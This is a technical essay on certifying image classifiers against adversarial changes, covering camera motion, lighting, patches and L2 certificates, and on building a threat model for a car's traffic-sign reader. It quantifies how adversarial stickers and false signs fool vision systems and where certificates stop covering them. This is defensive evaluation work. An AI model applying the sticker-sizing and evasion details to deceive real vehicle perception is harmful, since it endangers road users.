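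Their program tracks how each pixel's value changes as the camera moves through the range, and encloses the resulting curve between straight-line segments above and below. It uses a Lipschitz bound to calculate how far, at most, the curve could cross each line, then moves the line outward by that amount so that the curve stays enclosed. A verification program then tries to prove that every picture between the lines receives the same label. The method adds no noise and involves no sampling error, but it is practical only for small networks.

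Durand and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three collections. When the camera turned sideways by up to 5 degrees, the program certified 25% of MNIST digits, 7% of CIFAR-10 images and none of the German traffic signs. When the camera rotated around its line of sight, the figures were 61%, 69% and 0%. The program certified no traffic signs under any of the six kinds of movement they tried. They also tested a pilot-assistance network that detects whether the runway is visible. The program certified the network's answer on 16% of images when the camera moved by up to 10 cm, and on 1% when the camera turned by up to 1 degree.

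The classifiers may still be robust on some of the images that were not certified. The lines bound each pixel separately, so they allow combinations of values that no camera position could produce, and the proof fails if the classifier gets even one of these combinations wrong. In the traffic-sign tests, the verifier also ran out of time in 178 cases. The networks came from existing benchmarks, except for the runway network, which was trained without any robustness goal, so a network trained for camera motion might do better.

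For scenes with depth, a certificate needs a three-dimensional model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the MetaRoom benchmark, which uses a dense cloud of measured points to work out the highest and lowest value of each pixel as a camera moves inside a room. The pictures measure 32 by 56 pixels and have 20 possible labels. The camera typically moves a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates 0.00025 degrees. If its field of view is 60 degrees wide, that rotation shifts the picture by about one four-thousandth of a pixel.

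*Abstract Rendering* (2025) works with Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as a large collection of soft, coloured blobs. It processes a whole range of camera positions together through each rendering step, from placing the blobs to blending their colours by depth. This produces a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, and every image the scene can produce over that range falls within those limits. A verifier still has to prove that the classifier's label stays the same within the limits, and any such proof applies only to the model of the scene, so it does not cover objects missing from the model.

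Research on robot control considers camera movements closer in size to those of a loose mount. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) evaluates control policies with the camera displaced by up to 1 mm and turned by up to 1 degree along each of three axes. It draws these offsets at random, so the evaluation measures how policies cope with typical offsets rather than the worst one, which an attacker could choose.

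### Cameras combined with laser sensors

Many self-driving systems combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents the first certificates for such combinations. They apply to changes in the scene itself, where the car ahead turns by up to 30 degrees or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. These changes affect both sensors at once.

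The method resembles the series of balls that TSS uses for rotation. It divides the range into steps of 0.1 degrees or 1 cm, adds noise to both the picture and the laser points, and takes the median output over 1,000 noisy copies at each step. A constant label is not enough for a system that draws boxes around objects, so Huang and colleagues certify two properties separately: that the system always reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and that its box always overlaps the true one by at least half, measured as the boxes' shared volume divided by the total volume they cover.

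| System | Sensors | Car turned by up to 30°: detection certified (%) | Car turned by up to 30°: box certified (%) | Car 10–15 m away: detection certified (%) | Car 10–15 m away: box certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four systems scored perfectly under ordinary conditions, but only CLOCs kept any certified boxes over the full ranges. This suggests that a second sensor can help, but how a system combines the two sensors matters as much. FocalsConv was guaranteed to detect the turning car but not to locate it, and a vehicle needs the car's location to brake or steer around it.

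The experiments were small, with 62 scenarios for each kind of change, all from one town in a driving simulator. The pictures were 64 by 87 pixels, and the confidence was 95%. The proof also assumes that, within each tiny step, the largest change to the sensor data occurs at one end of the step. TSS can use a Lipschitz bound instead of this assumption because rotating a picture follows a known formula. The simulator has no such formula, so Huang and colleagues checked the assumption by experiment.

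### Choosing the range

Each of these certificates needs a range chosen in advance, and the choice affects how the system is built. With 100,000 unanimous votes, brightness smoothing at σ = 0.1 can certify a shift of at most 0.38. Certifying a shift of 0.4 requires a larger σ and usually a network trained for that σ. Widening the range can reduce the share of certified images slightly or drastically. Certified accuracy in *TSS* hardly changed when the brightness range grew from 0.4 to 0.5, but in tests by Durand and colleagues, the share of verified MNIST digits fell from 76% for sideways turns of up to 1 degree to 25% for turns of up to 5 degrees and zero for turns of up to 10 degrees.

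Only tests are available for changes outside the certified range or of another kind. Li and colleagues took a network trained for blur, shifts, brightness and contrast and tested it on ImageNet pictures with severe simulated fog, snow, frost and similar damage. It classified 21.9% of them correctly, compared with 18.3% for an undefended network and 25.7% for one trained with AugMix, a method that offers no certificates.

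### Combined changes

Separate proofs for rotation and brightness do not cover a picture that is both rotated and brighter, because that picture is outside the range of each proof. The proofs may also apply to different classifiers. The 70.0% figure for brightness is for a network that votes over random brightness levels, while the 30.4% figure for rotation is for another that votes over noisy pixels. A system has to use one of these networks or a third designed for both changes.

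Combined certificates also have to share a single margin. For brightness and contrast, the TSS condition is roughly

√((k/σ)² + (b/τ)²) < Φ⁻¹(pA)

where k is the change in contrast, b the change in brightness, and σ and τ (tau) are the noise levels for each. Suppose that Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.2, which corresponds to 88% of the votes. A contrast change equal to its noise level gives a value of 1 and passes. So does a brightness change equal to its own. Both together give √2, or 1.41, and fail.

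Where the method relies on a series of balls, combining transformations also multiplies the number of balls needed. If rotation alone needs 1,400 balls and scaling needs a similar number, covering every combination of the two takes about two million. On ImageNet, *TSS* reports results for rotation with brightness and scaling with brightness, but not for rotation with scaling.

### Lamps and shadows

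A uniform brightness shift describes most lighting changes poorly. A lamp on one side of a room brightens near surfaces more than distant ones, and a coloured lamp changes red, green and blue by different amounts. Suppose a lamp adds 0.2 to the values at the left edge of a picture, falling steadily to nothing at the right edge. The closest uniform shift is 0.1, which leaves a difference with an L2 size of 388 × 0.058, or about 22. The combined certificates in *TSS* allow an extra L2 change of only 0.05.

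Durand and colleagues note that limits on pixel values may fail to model physical changes such as shadows and changes of viewpoint. A transformation certificate could in principle describe a shadow by its own parameters. The triangular shadows that Zhong and colleagues cast on traffic signs take seven numbers, two for each corner and one for the darkness, but a tree's shadow can't be described so briefly. Even for the triangles, testing 20 values of each of the seven numbers would require 1.28 billion pictures, and a proof would still have to cover the values in between.

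## Is an L2 certificate still worth having?

An L2 certificate covers almost none of the changes that patch and transformation certificates address, and researchers disagree about whether it is still worth having. Mangal and colleagues defended it in 2023 but conceded that its practical impact was unclear, since companies deploy vulnerable models and rarely adopt certified defences. In *Position* (2025), Cullen and colleagues argued that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

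### The case for a minimal requirement

Mangal and colleagues treat robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical systems. A change too faint to see does not affect what a picture shows, so a network that changes its answer must be relying on something irrelevant. They compare such a network to a classifier that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. They also doubt that more data will solve the problem, because adversarial examples rarely occur among natural pictures.

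If L2 robustness is treated as a minimal requirement, the result is informative mainly when a model fails. A model that passes may still misread a sign with a sticker on it. A model can also be protected against other changes without being L2 robust. Levine and Feizi's patch-certified classifier, for example, was no better than an unprotected one against faint changes.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that the methods carry over to other kinds of change. Li and colleagues' brightness and rotation certificates support this claim, since both adapt randomized smoothing. That is a good reason for the research, but a weaker reason to put an L2 certificate on a particular product, because a team worried about brightness can certify brightness directly.

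Ideally, a certificate would cover every picture that still shows the same object. Mangal and colleagues reply that nobody can specify this condition in a form that a proof could use. A second network could check whether two pictures show the same thing, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. Tramèr and colleagues' work supports this view, because they prove that a perfect measure of similarity is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. But narrower conditions, such as "any patch of 35 by 35 pixels", are just as exact as an L2 ball, so the difficulty of defining meaning in general doesn't favour L2 over them.

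Their argument about the cycle of attack and defence holds for attacks within the certified radius. If that radius is 1, no future attack of that size can change the label. Attackers can respond by making larger changes, as the spoofing attacks did, or by measuring size differently. A theorem in *Position* shows how weak an L2 certificate is against an attacker who limits the largest change to any single value. For an image with 150,528 values, an L2 radius of 1 rules out such attacks only if they change each value by at most 1/388, or about two thirds of a grey level.

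The last argument comes from Mangal and colleagues, who cite safety proofs for machines that act on camera images. In these proofs, a more accurate vision model can give a stronger guarantee for the entire machine. They add that models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on images where their answers are stable. A vehicle could therefore rely on stable answers and slow down when it gets an unstable one. However, training for robustness may weaken the same proofs if it lowers overall accuracy. Stable answers can also be wrong, and an attacker can search for images that get stable but wrong answers.

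### An attacker both too weak and too strong

Like others before them, Mangal and colleagues set out the main objection to the L2 threat model. Its attacker is too weak because real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small, and too strong because it can set every pixel value independently, which requires complete control of the input.

A person with a sticker or a lamp can't control each pixel of the image and isn't limited to a small L2 change. Someone who has broken into the camera's software can control each pixel, but could also replace the whole picture. An advertiser trying to get past an ad blocker is closer to the attacker that an L2 certificate assumes, because the advertiser chooses every pixel of the advertisement, but they can also redesign it completely as long as it still sells the product.

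An L2 certificate's limit on the size of a change leaves out most physical attacks. Allowing the attacker to alter every pixel also makes the classifier less accurate, because it has to resist combinations of changes that hardly anyone could produce. These faults would matter less if training against this unrealistic attacker also protected a model against realistic ones.

### The word "guarantee"

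Cullen and colleagues also warn in *Position* that words such as "certified" and "guarantee" suggest protection in all circumstances. Operators who believe their system is certifiably robust may see no need for other safeguards. Cullen and colleagues respond to the argument that partial protection is still better than none by saying that false confidence could draw attention away from more effective measures.

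This warning is a prediction about human behaviour, and the paper does not measure how engineers or buyers read certificates. It calls for such studies and cites early research on how explanations of differential privacy, a mathematical way of protecting personal data, affect users' expectations. The warning is plausible because the limits of an L2 certificate are hard to judge from its radius alone. Few buyers would guess, for example, that a radius of 1 does not cover brightening a stored picture by one grey level.

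Cullen and colleagues call a missing certificate the only reliable information that a system's operator can act on, while Mangal and colleagues stress that it proves nothing about the image. The two views are compatible if the operator treats a missing certificate as a reason for caution and not as evidence of an attack.

### Does L2 training help against other changes?

Mangal and colleagues cite findings that L2 robustness can improve robustness of other kinds. Kang, Sun and colleagues measured this on 100 ImageNet classes in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They trained networks on adversarial examples with L2 perturbations of various sizes, then tested them on six kinds of attack not used in training: simulated fog, simulated snow, warping, a striped noise pattern, changes to the image's compressed JPEG form, and changes with a limited L1 norm.

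For each attack, they added up a network's accuracy at six attack strengths, divided the sum by the best accuracy that training against that attack achieved, and multiplied by 100. A score of 50 means the network was half as accurate as networks trained against it.

| Size of L2 changes in training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score against L2 attacks | Mean score against six other attacks |
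|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 0.6 | 86.6 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.4 | 84.7 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| 4.7 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| 9.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| 18.8 | 68.3 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Training on the smallest L2 changes nearly doubled the mean score and reduced ordinary accuracy by only 0.1 points. Increasing the size beyond 9.4 reduced accuracy without improving the score. L2 training also did better than training that limited the change to each pixel value, whose mean score peaked at 42.3.

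The mean hides some weaknesses, though. Including the L1 attack, which is similar to L2, probably raises it. An L2-trained network resisted slight warping well but failed against stronger warping. The fog and snow were also worst cases chosen by an algorithm. Random fog and snow had little effect on classifiers, so the scores are weak evidence of performance in ordinary bad weather.

More recent results are less encouraging. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 changes of up to 0.5 and tested it against 12 attacks. They also trained a version with a penalty for large changes in the network's scores when an attacker alters the image.

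| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | L2 training | L2 training with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| L2 changes of up to 0.5 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| Changes to the compressed JPEG form | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| Smooth warping | 45.1 | 48.8 |
| Recolouring | 33.7 | 51.0 |
| Simulated snow | 24.6 | 28.7 |
| Fine-grained warping | 0.8 | 17.4 |
| Worst of all 12 attacks on each image | 0.1 | 5.9 |

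Almost no image survived all 12 attacks, and fine-grained warping alone defeated the L2-trained network nearly every time. The table doesn't show how much of the remaining accuracy came from the L2 training, and its smaller differences may be noise. In the paper's main experiment, a network with the same kind of training kept 44.9% accuracy under recolouring, 11 points more than in the table.

Dai and colleagues also explain why the penalty helps. They prove that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks depends on how far each attack can move its scores. A Lipschitz bound limits that movement too, but only in proportion to L2 distance. Brightening a picture by 0.1 is a change of L2 size 38.8, so even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the network's scores could move by as much as 38.8. The L2 bound is too weak to prove protection against such changes, so any protection that carries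 over to them has to be measured.

Protecting against several threats can also involve trade-offs. When Dai and colleagues trained their L2 network further on fine-grained warping alone, its accuracy rose from 2.1% to 54.5% against warping but fell from 69.7% to 45.5% against L2 attacks. Training from scratch against L2 attacks, warping, recolouring and changes limited per pixel together gave at most 37.4% accuracy under the worst of the four.

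Neither study's attacks include patches or rotations. L2 training may not help against patches, because of their size. A patch only 11 pixels square with an RMS change of 0.5 reaches an L2 size of 9.4, so even the network with the best mean score in the 2019 study had not trained on changes as large as an ordinary sticker. A fair test would compare the same network with and without L2 training, because patches affect some ordinary networks much more than others. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that ready-made patches cut the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 76.1% to 29.8%, but that of VGG-16 only from 78.3% to 46.5%.

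Li and colleagues tested their network, built to withstand pixel noise, against rotation and scaling attacks. It did about as well as an undefended network under rotation and considerably worse under scaling.

Robust training may also help attackers. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa trained 36 image classifiers for *Defense That Attacks* (2025) and found that adversarial examples built on adversarially trained models fooled other models more often than examples built on standard models. Publishing a robust model may therefore give attackers a better tool against other models.

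Kang et al. and Dai et al. both used adversarial training, which provides no certificate. Their results suggest that learning to resist small L2 changes often helps against other changes that add a pattern to the picture, but helps much less against changes that move pixels. The results don't show that a larger certified radius on a particular image makes that image safer against any of these attacks.

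### The price in accuracy and computing

The network that Hu and colleagues trained for radius 1 mislabels 59% of unaltered ImageNet images, compared with about 11% for the best ordinary classifier in the earlier smoothing tests. A system that rarely faces small L2 attacks would make far more mistakes with the certified network than with the ordinary one.

Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss is not inevitable. If images with different true labels are at least twice the radius apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. They cite a proof by Leino (2023) that, for some such classifier, a simple Lipschitz certificate gives the exact distance to the nearest change of label. At radius 1, the images need to be only 2 apart, and typical ImageNet photographs of different things are about 130 apart. The condition is therefore plausible, but the proof doesn't show how to train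 such a classifier, and Leino notes that the classifier may need a much larger network.

Recent progress gives this argument some support. At radius 1, Hu and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 41.0%, up from 18.8% for an earlier Lipschitz network. On 400 ImageNet classes, making their network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth eventually stopped helping, with certified accuracy almost the same at 64 and 128 layers. The choice of architecture is also restricted, because the attention layers in transformers have no Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified by this method at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

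Smoothing works with transformers, but it needs thousands of runs per image. Lin and colleagues replace the repeated runs with a formula, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Another proposal saves more time by weakening the guarantee.

### Certificates that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes how to set up the quick single-run check introduced earlier. The designer first decides how often the check may be wrong, for example on 5% of all inputs. The preparation then has three steps:

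1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images typical of those the system will receive, and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. Add noise to each image once and record how confident the classifier is in its label.
3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold at which images that failed the full certificate rarely pass.

In use, the system takes a majority vote over 50 noisy copies to choose the label and makes one more run for the check, or 51 runs instead of 2,000. The threshold must allow for an attacker who alters the image before the noise is added. If α is the permitted error rate, r the radius and σ the noise level, the error rate on the calibration images must therefore stay below

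Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The procedure counts one extra error to be safe, so with 500 calibration images it can't establish a rate below 1/501, or 0.2%. That is above the 0.08% limit, so the basic version approves nothing at a radius of 0.75.

| Radius | Images certified by full smoothing (%) | Images approved by quick check (%) | Measured false approvals (% of all images) |
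|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 64.9 | 46.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 54.7 | 29.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 45.5 | 0 | – |

A system can also run full smoothing whenever the quick check rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, this approved 72.4% of images with an average of 829 runs. A calibration that uses more compute, with up to 20,000 noisy copies of each image, makes a radius of 0.75 possible.

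The 5% limit applies to all inputs, including those the check rejects, so if 56% of images pass, up to 9% of those could carry a label changed by an attacker. Error rates can be higher for some classes, and the guarantee weakens if the images in use differ from the calibration set. It also assumes that attackers don't control which kinds of image arrive. The paper suggests uses such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to call the full certificate. An average over other images is much less reassuring for a car approaching one particular sign.

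### Questions that an L2 certificate answers

Brau and colleagues point out that the mathematics applies even without an attacker, because an adversarial example is the worst case of noise. An L2 certificate is most useful when someone can put a firm limit on the total change to an input but can't predict its pattern.

Rounding is one example. Storing a picture in whole grey levels changes each value by at most half a level, so the L2 distance from the unrounded picture is at most 388 × 0.5/255, or 0.76. A certificate with a larger radius proves that this rounding can't change the label. If the outputs of two programs that resize photographs differ by at most one grey level at each value, the L2 distance between them is at most 1.52. In both cases an engineer must show that the limit holds for every value and that nothing else differs between the two arrays. Rounding errors inside the network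 need a separate analysis.

It is harder to say whether a certificate is worth having for sensor noise. Random noise with an RMS of one grey level has an L2 size of 1.52, which hardly varies between images because each has so many pixel values. But random noise almost never points in the most harmful direction, so testing with recorded noise may be an easier way to check the classifier. A certificate is more useful when the noise could have any pattern, as with electrical interference of known strength. The engineer would need to measure the interference at the classifier's input under the worst operating conditions, and show that enough images have a certified radius larger than its L2 size.

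Shrinking the photograph can help by averaging out noise. If software averages blocks of 16 by 16 pixels to produce the 224-pixel input, independent noise of five grey levels falls to about 0.3, and its L2 size falls to 0.48. Broad bands of interference don't average out, so at the same strength they could still have an L2 size of 7.6, several times the largest radius in the ImageNet comparison.

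## How is a threat model matched to a deployment?

An L2 certificate suits rounding or interference of known strength because an engineer can show that the total change stays under a limit. Few cameras in use come with such a limit. A team that wants a guarantee for one of them has to start from the place where it works, and find out what can change there, by how much, and who could cause it. The work has seven steps:

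1. List every point an attacker can reach, from the object in front of the camera to the software behind it.
2. Limit each change by its cost, the access it needs and how soon someone would notice it.
3. Add the changes that happen without an attacker.
4. Describe each change in numbers that someone can measure on site.
5. Choose a proof, a test or an operating restriction for each change.
6. Check the whole system, including the parts before and after the classifier.
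7. Write down what remains uncovered.

The main example below is a camera in a car that reads traffic signs.

### What an attacker can reach

Anyone on the street can put a sticker on the sign, paint it or replace it. Changing the light takes a piece of cardboard or a projector near the sign. To put a sticker on the lens, the attacker has to touch the car. A lamp or an object near the sign can change the camera's automatic settings and the detector's crop from a distance, so these are easier to reach than they look. The stored image file is the hardest to reach because the attacker has to break into the car's software or the maker's update servers, but doing so could let them alter the images in a whole fleet at once.

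The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 (NIST, 2025), provides a common vocabulary for this step. It classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. One attacker may want a sign reader to read a 30 as 80, while another only wants it to stop working. Knowledge ranges from full access to the network ("white-box") to only the system's answers ("black-box"). A proof holds whatever the attacker knows, so the attacker's knowledge matters mainly for tests. A test with a black-box attacker reveals little about how the system would perform against an attacker who has a copy of the network.

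### How much freedom the attacker has

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five levels of freedom:

| Type of input | What the attacker must respect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Starts from a given image, and nobody may see a difference | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving change | Starts from a given image, which must still show the same thing | Illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
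| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks genuine to a person | Disguise worn past security guards |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries the intended content | Spam, or banned pictures on social media |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A small L2 limit fits the first row best, but still poorly, because shifting an image by one pixel is hard to see yet large in L2. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, but found none. Attackers often benefit from being less conspicuous, but if an invisible change fails, they can make a visible one or start from another image.

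NIST has since collected cases that support the same conclusion. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no mathematical optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, including with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. These cases include only attempts that someone noticed, so subtler attacks could be missing.

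The stop sign was the most common example in early papers on small changes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either takes less skill than computing a pattern, and works at every distance and in any light. Signs also blow over in storms, some junctions are missing signs, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A self-driving car has to handle all of these cases, however robust its classifier is.

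The most useful threat model for the sign reader covers content-preserving changes, which leave a sign that people can still read correctly. Nobody may report such a sign for months, and a more robust classifier can help the car read it in the meantime. Other parts of the car have to handle replaced signs and missing signs, since a more robust classifier can't help when there is no sign to read.

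### Cost, access and the chance of being noticed

A published attack shows that the attack is possible, but a threat model also needs to account for how hard it is to repeat. Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divide this difficulty into two parts in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Reproducibility is whether a competent outsider can rebuild the attack from the published paper and code. Applicability is whether the rebuilt attack works in conditions the attacker doesn't control.

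One study tested GRAPHITE, a published method for designing stickers for traffic signs, with full access to the classifier. Rebuilding the method took a lot of programming time because the GRAPHITE paper left out settings and the code had faults. The paper reported that the sticker patterns worked in 77.5% of simulated views. The rebuilt version reached 75.4% with the same kinds of views and 55.0% with different ones, so the patterns were partly fitted to the views used to design them.

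Success dropped further as the simulation became more realistic. In a separate set of tests, the success rate started at 70%, and a change of perspective alone cut it to 23%. It was between 7% and 18% when the perspective, brightness, colour saturation and hue all changed and the patch sat slightly crooked. In a laboratory test with printed patches on a real stop sign, turning the camera slightly changed the result. Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that such attacks would take significant resources and knowledge on real roads.

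That conclusion covers one method in one year, and most of the work they describe was programming, which a good public program would remove. By 2025 another team had made two production cars display false signs in 97% of runs. A feasibility estimate can therefore help rank threats, but it is a weak reason to leave one out, and it needs a date and a review.

How often attackers appear also affects which network to use. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a robustly trained model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation applies to the traffic-sign networks of Saxena and colleagues. Training ResNet-50 on masked signs lowered its accuracy on clean signs from 96.1% to 93.7% and raised it on attacked signs from 74.6% to 85.7%, with the patch defence running in both cases. If all errors are equally harmful, the training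 is worthwhile only when more than 18% of signs carry an adversarial patch. If an error on an attacked sign is ten times as harmful as one on a clean sign, the threshold falls to about 2%.

### Certifying only what the attacker controls

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applies steps 1 and 5 outside vision. The system classifies a network connection as an attack or normal traffic from a summary of its measurements. Li sorts these measurements by how much control an attacker has over them. An attacker directly sets the size of the packets they send, influences some timing statistics only indirectly, and can't set the size of the server's replies. The method adds smoothing noise only to the directly controlled measurements, which number 14 to 27 depending on the dataset.

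On one dataset, adding noise only to the controlled measurements cut abstentions to 8%, from 68% with noise on every measurement. Most of that gain arose because the network had been trained with noise on the controlled measurements only. When the comparison network was trained on the same noise it was tested with, the advantage on that dataset shrank to between 4 and 19 percentage points of certified accuracy. Noise on an equally large random set of measurements did about as well as noise on the controlled ones. The choice of measurements determines what the certificate means, but the certificate is large enough to use mainly because the network is trained on the same noise.

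### From centimetres to pixels

For the sign reader, the closest available proof is the patch certificate that Saxena and colleagues tested on German traffic signs. It covers any single square patch of up to 35 by 35 pixels in a 224-by-224-pixel image, or 2.4% of the area. To compare this limit with real stickers, the team has to convert between pixels and centimetres.

The margin a detector leaves around a sign can determine whether the same certificate covers the same sticker. Suppose a sign is 60 cm wide and has a square sticker 10 cm wide on it. If the detector crops exactly to the sign's edges, the sticker fills (10/60)², or 2.8%, of the crop, and the certificate doesn't cover it. If the crop is 70 cm wide, the sticker fills (10/70)², or 2.0%, and the certificate does cover it. The crop must be at least about 64 cm wide for the certificate to cover this sticker.

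However, a sticker's area alone doesn't show whether the certificate applies. If the same sticker is turned 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it is 14.1 cm wide. In the 70 cm crop that square is 45 pixels wide, so the certificate no longer applies, although the sticker still fills 2.0% of the picture. A round sticker 10 cm across fits in a 10 cm square at any angle.

Distance matters too, because a far-off sign covers few camera pixels and software has to enlarge it. Blur at the sticker's edge grows along with the picture. If the edge spreads by one camera pixel on each side, the altered region in the classifier's input has a width of

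224 × (s/w + 2/N)

pixels, where s is the width of the sticker and w the width of the crop, both in centimetres, and N is the width of the crop in camera pixels. For a 10 cm sticker and a 70 cm crop, the result stays within 35 only if N is at least 150. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view reaches that point about 8 metres from the sign. Widening the crop to 80 cm lowers the requirement to 64 camera pixels, which the same camera reaches at about 21 metres.

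PatchCleanser, the defence behind this certificate, needed an average of 0.67 seconds per picture in its developers' tests. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 8 metres certified with the 70 cm crop in just over half a second, which is too short for one complete reading. It covers the 21 metres certified with the 80 cm crop in 1.5 seconds, which is enough for two.

With the wider crop, each 66-pixel-wide mask hides 24 cm of the scene instead of 21 cm, leaving less of the sign for the classifier to use. Saxena and colleagues certified 60.0% of test signs with their best network, but they measured this on the crops in their dataset, so a team that changes the crop has to measure it again.

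### A second sticker, exposure, crops and shadows

A second sticker costs almost nothing, so neither cost nor access is a reason to exclude it from the threat model. Two small stickers count as one patch if a single permitted square contains both. If they are farther apart, the one-patch proof does not apply. Proofs for two patches exist, but they are slow and certify few images. For now, the sign reader needs to be tested against separated stickers and needs an operating rule, such as regular inspection of the signs on its routes.

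**Exposure** has one parameter, the factor by which the light changes. Many cameras store values on a curve, so doubling the light multiplies a stored value by about 1.37. A mid-grey of 0.5 rises to 0.69, while a dark 0.1 rises only to 0.14. A certificate for a uniform brightness shift fits this poorly because it assumes every pixel changes by the same amount, but the team can check every case instead. Between half and double the light, rounding to whole grey levels leaves fewer than 18,000 versions of a stored picture. The check has to use the car's defended classifier, which needs at least 36 runs per version, or about 650,000 runs in total. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes 11 minutes per test image. The result is exact for the formula, but a real camera also loses detail in bright areas and adds noise in dark ones, so the team should compare the result with photographs of real signs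 at several exposures.

The range of **crop positions** comes from the detector's logs. If the detector's box shifts by up to three camera pixels in each direction, there are 7 × 7 = 49 possible crops, and the classifier can check them all. If the box also changes in size, the number grows but stays finite. A narrower box increases the sticker's share of the crop, so the margin has to allow for the smallest box the detector produces.

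No usable proof covers **shadows**, because describing one takes too many numbers. The team can run a search program to find out how much harm a deliberately chosen shadow can do, and record ordinary approaches to the sign to learn how often natural shadows cause errors. If the car misreads the sign in none of 300 independent approaches, the true error rate on similar roads is below 1% with 95% confidence. Dirt, snow, faded paint and tilted posts need the same kind of recording.

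All these checks treat one change at a time, but a sticker can appear on an overexposed sign in a badly placed crop. Proving the patch result at every exposure would take 666 runs for each of the 18,000 versions, or about 12 million per image. At the same speed, 1,000 test images would take more than four months, even without crops. The team can't multiply or add the separate certified shares to get a combined one, but it can sample combinations at random and report the result as a test.

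### From one frame to the whole car

A certificate for the classifier covers only what happens after the detector has found the sign. The sticker's share of the crop stays the same as the car approaches, because the crop grows with the sign. But the detector searches the full frame, where a 10 cm sticker is 8 pixels wide at 20 metres and 33 pixels wide at 5 metres. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey of patch certificates by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, lists this growth among the unsolved problems. It also reports that most of the 17 defences reviewed only classify images, and that the defences with the best results need 10 to 100 times as much computing as an undefended model.

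The parts of a system that come after the classifier can make an attack harder or easier. Many production cars keep a sign in memory once they have recognized it, as Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) discovered in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested published attacks meant to hide signs from four car models. The attacks worked in 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Memory may explain only part of the gap.

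How many readings the car needs before it stores a sign is a design choice, and it works in opposite directions for the two kinds of attack. The earlier example had 20 independent frames, a sticker that hides a real sign in 90% of them and a pattern that creates a false sign in 10%. Waiting for three readings instead of one changes both results:

| Readings needed to store a sign | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
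|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% of drives | 88% of drives |
| 3 | 68% of drives | 32% of drives |

Neither setting is safer in general, because obeying a false "stop" on a motorway and missing a real stop sign at a junction are both dangerous. The team may therefore want a different number for each type of sign. Real frames resemble one another, which weakens the effect in both columns.

If the car also has a digital map and always uses the lower of the map's limit and the camera's, an attacker can't speed it up by making a 30 look like an 80. They can still slow it down with a false 5, or hide a temporary roadworks limit that the map doesn't contain. A laser sensor can confirm that a solid plate stands at the roadside. This helps against a sign projected onto a wall but does little against a sticker on a genuine sign. Xiang and colleagues leave open whether a proof for a complete vehicle would be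 easier, because one sensor can back up another, or harder, because the system is more complex.

For the sign reader with an 80 cm crop, the threat model now looks like this:

| Change | Range | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sticker | Upright, up to 10 cm wide, within 21 metres | Patch certificate, for the share of test signs that pass | Larger or tilted stickers; small repaints that really change the number |
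| Two stickers | Both inside one upright 10 cm square | Same certificate | Stickers farther apart |
| Exposure | Half to double the light | Check of every stored version | Sensor noise, lost highlights, uneven light |
| Crop position | Up to 3 camera pixels each way | Check of all 49 crops | Changes of size; movement by part of a pixel |
| Shadow | Triangles that leave 20% to 70% of the lightness | Search program and recorded drives | No proof; branches and poles |
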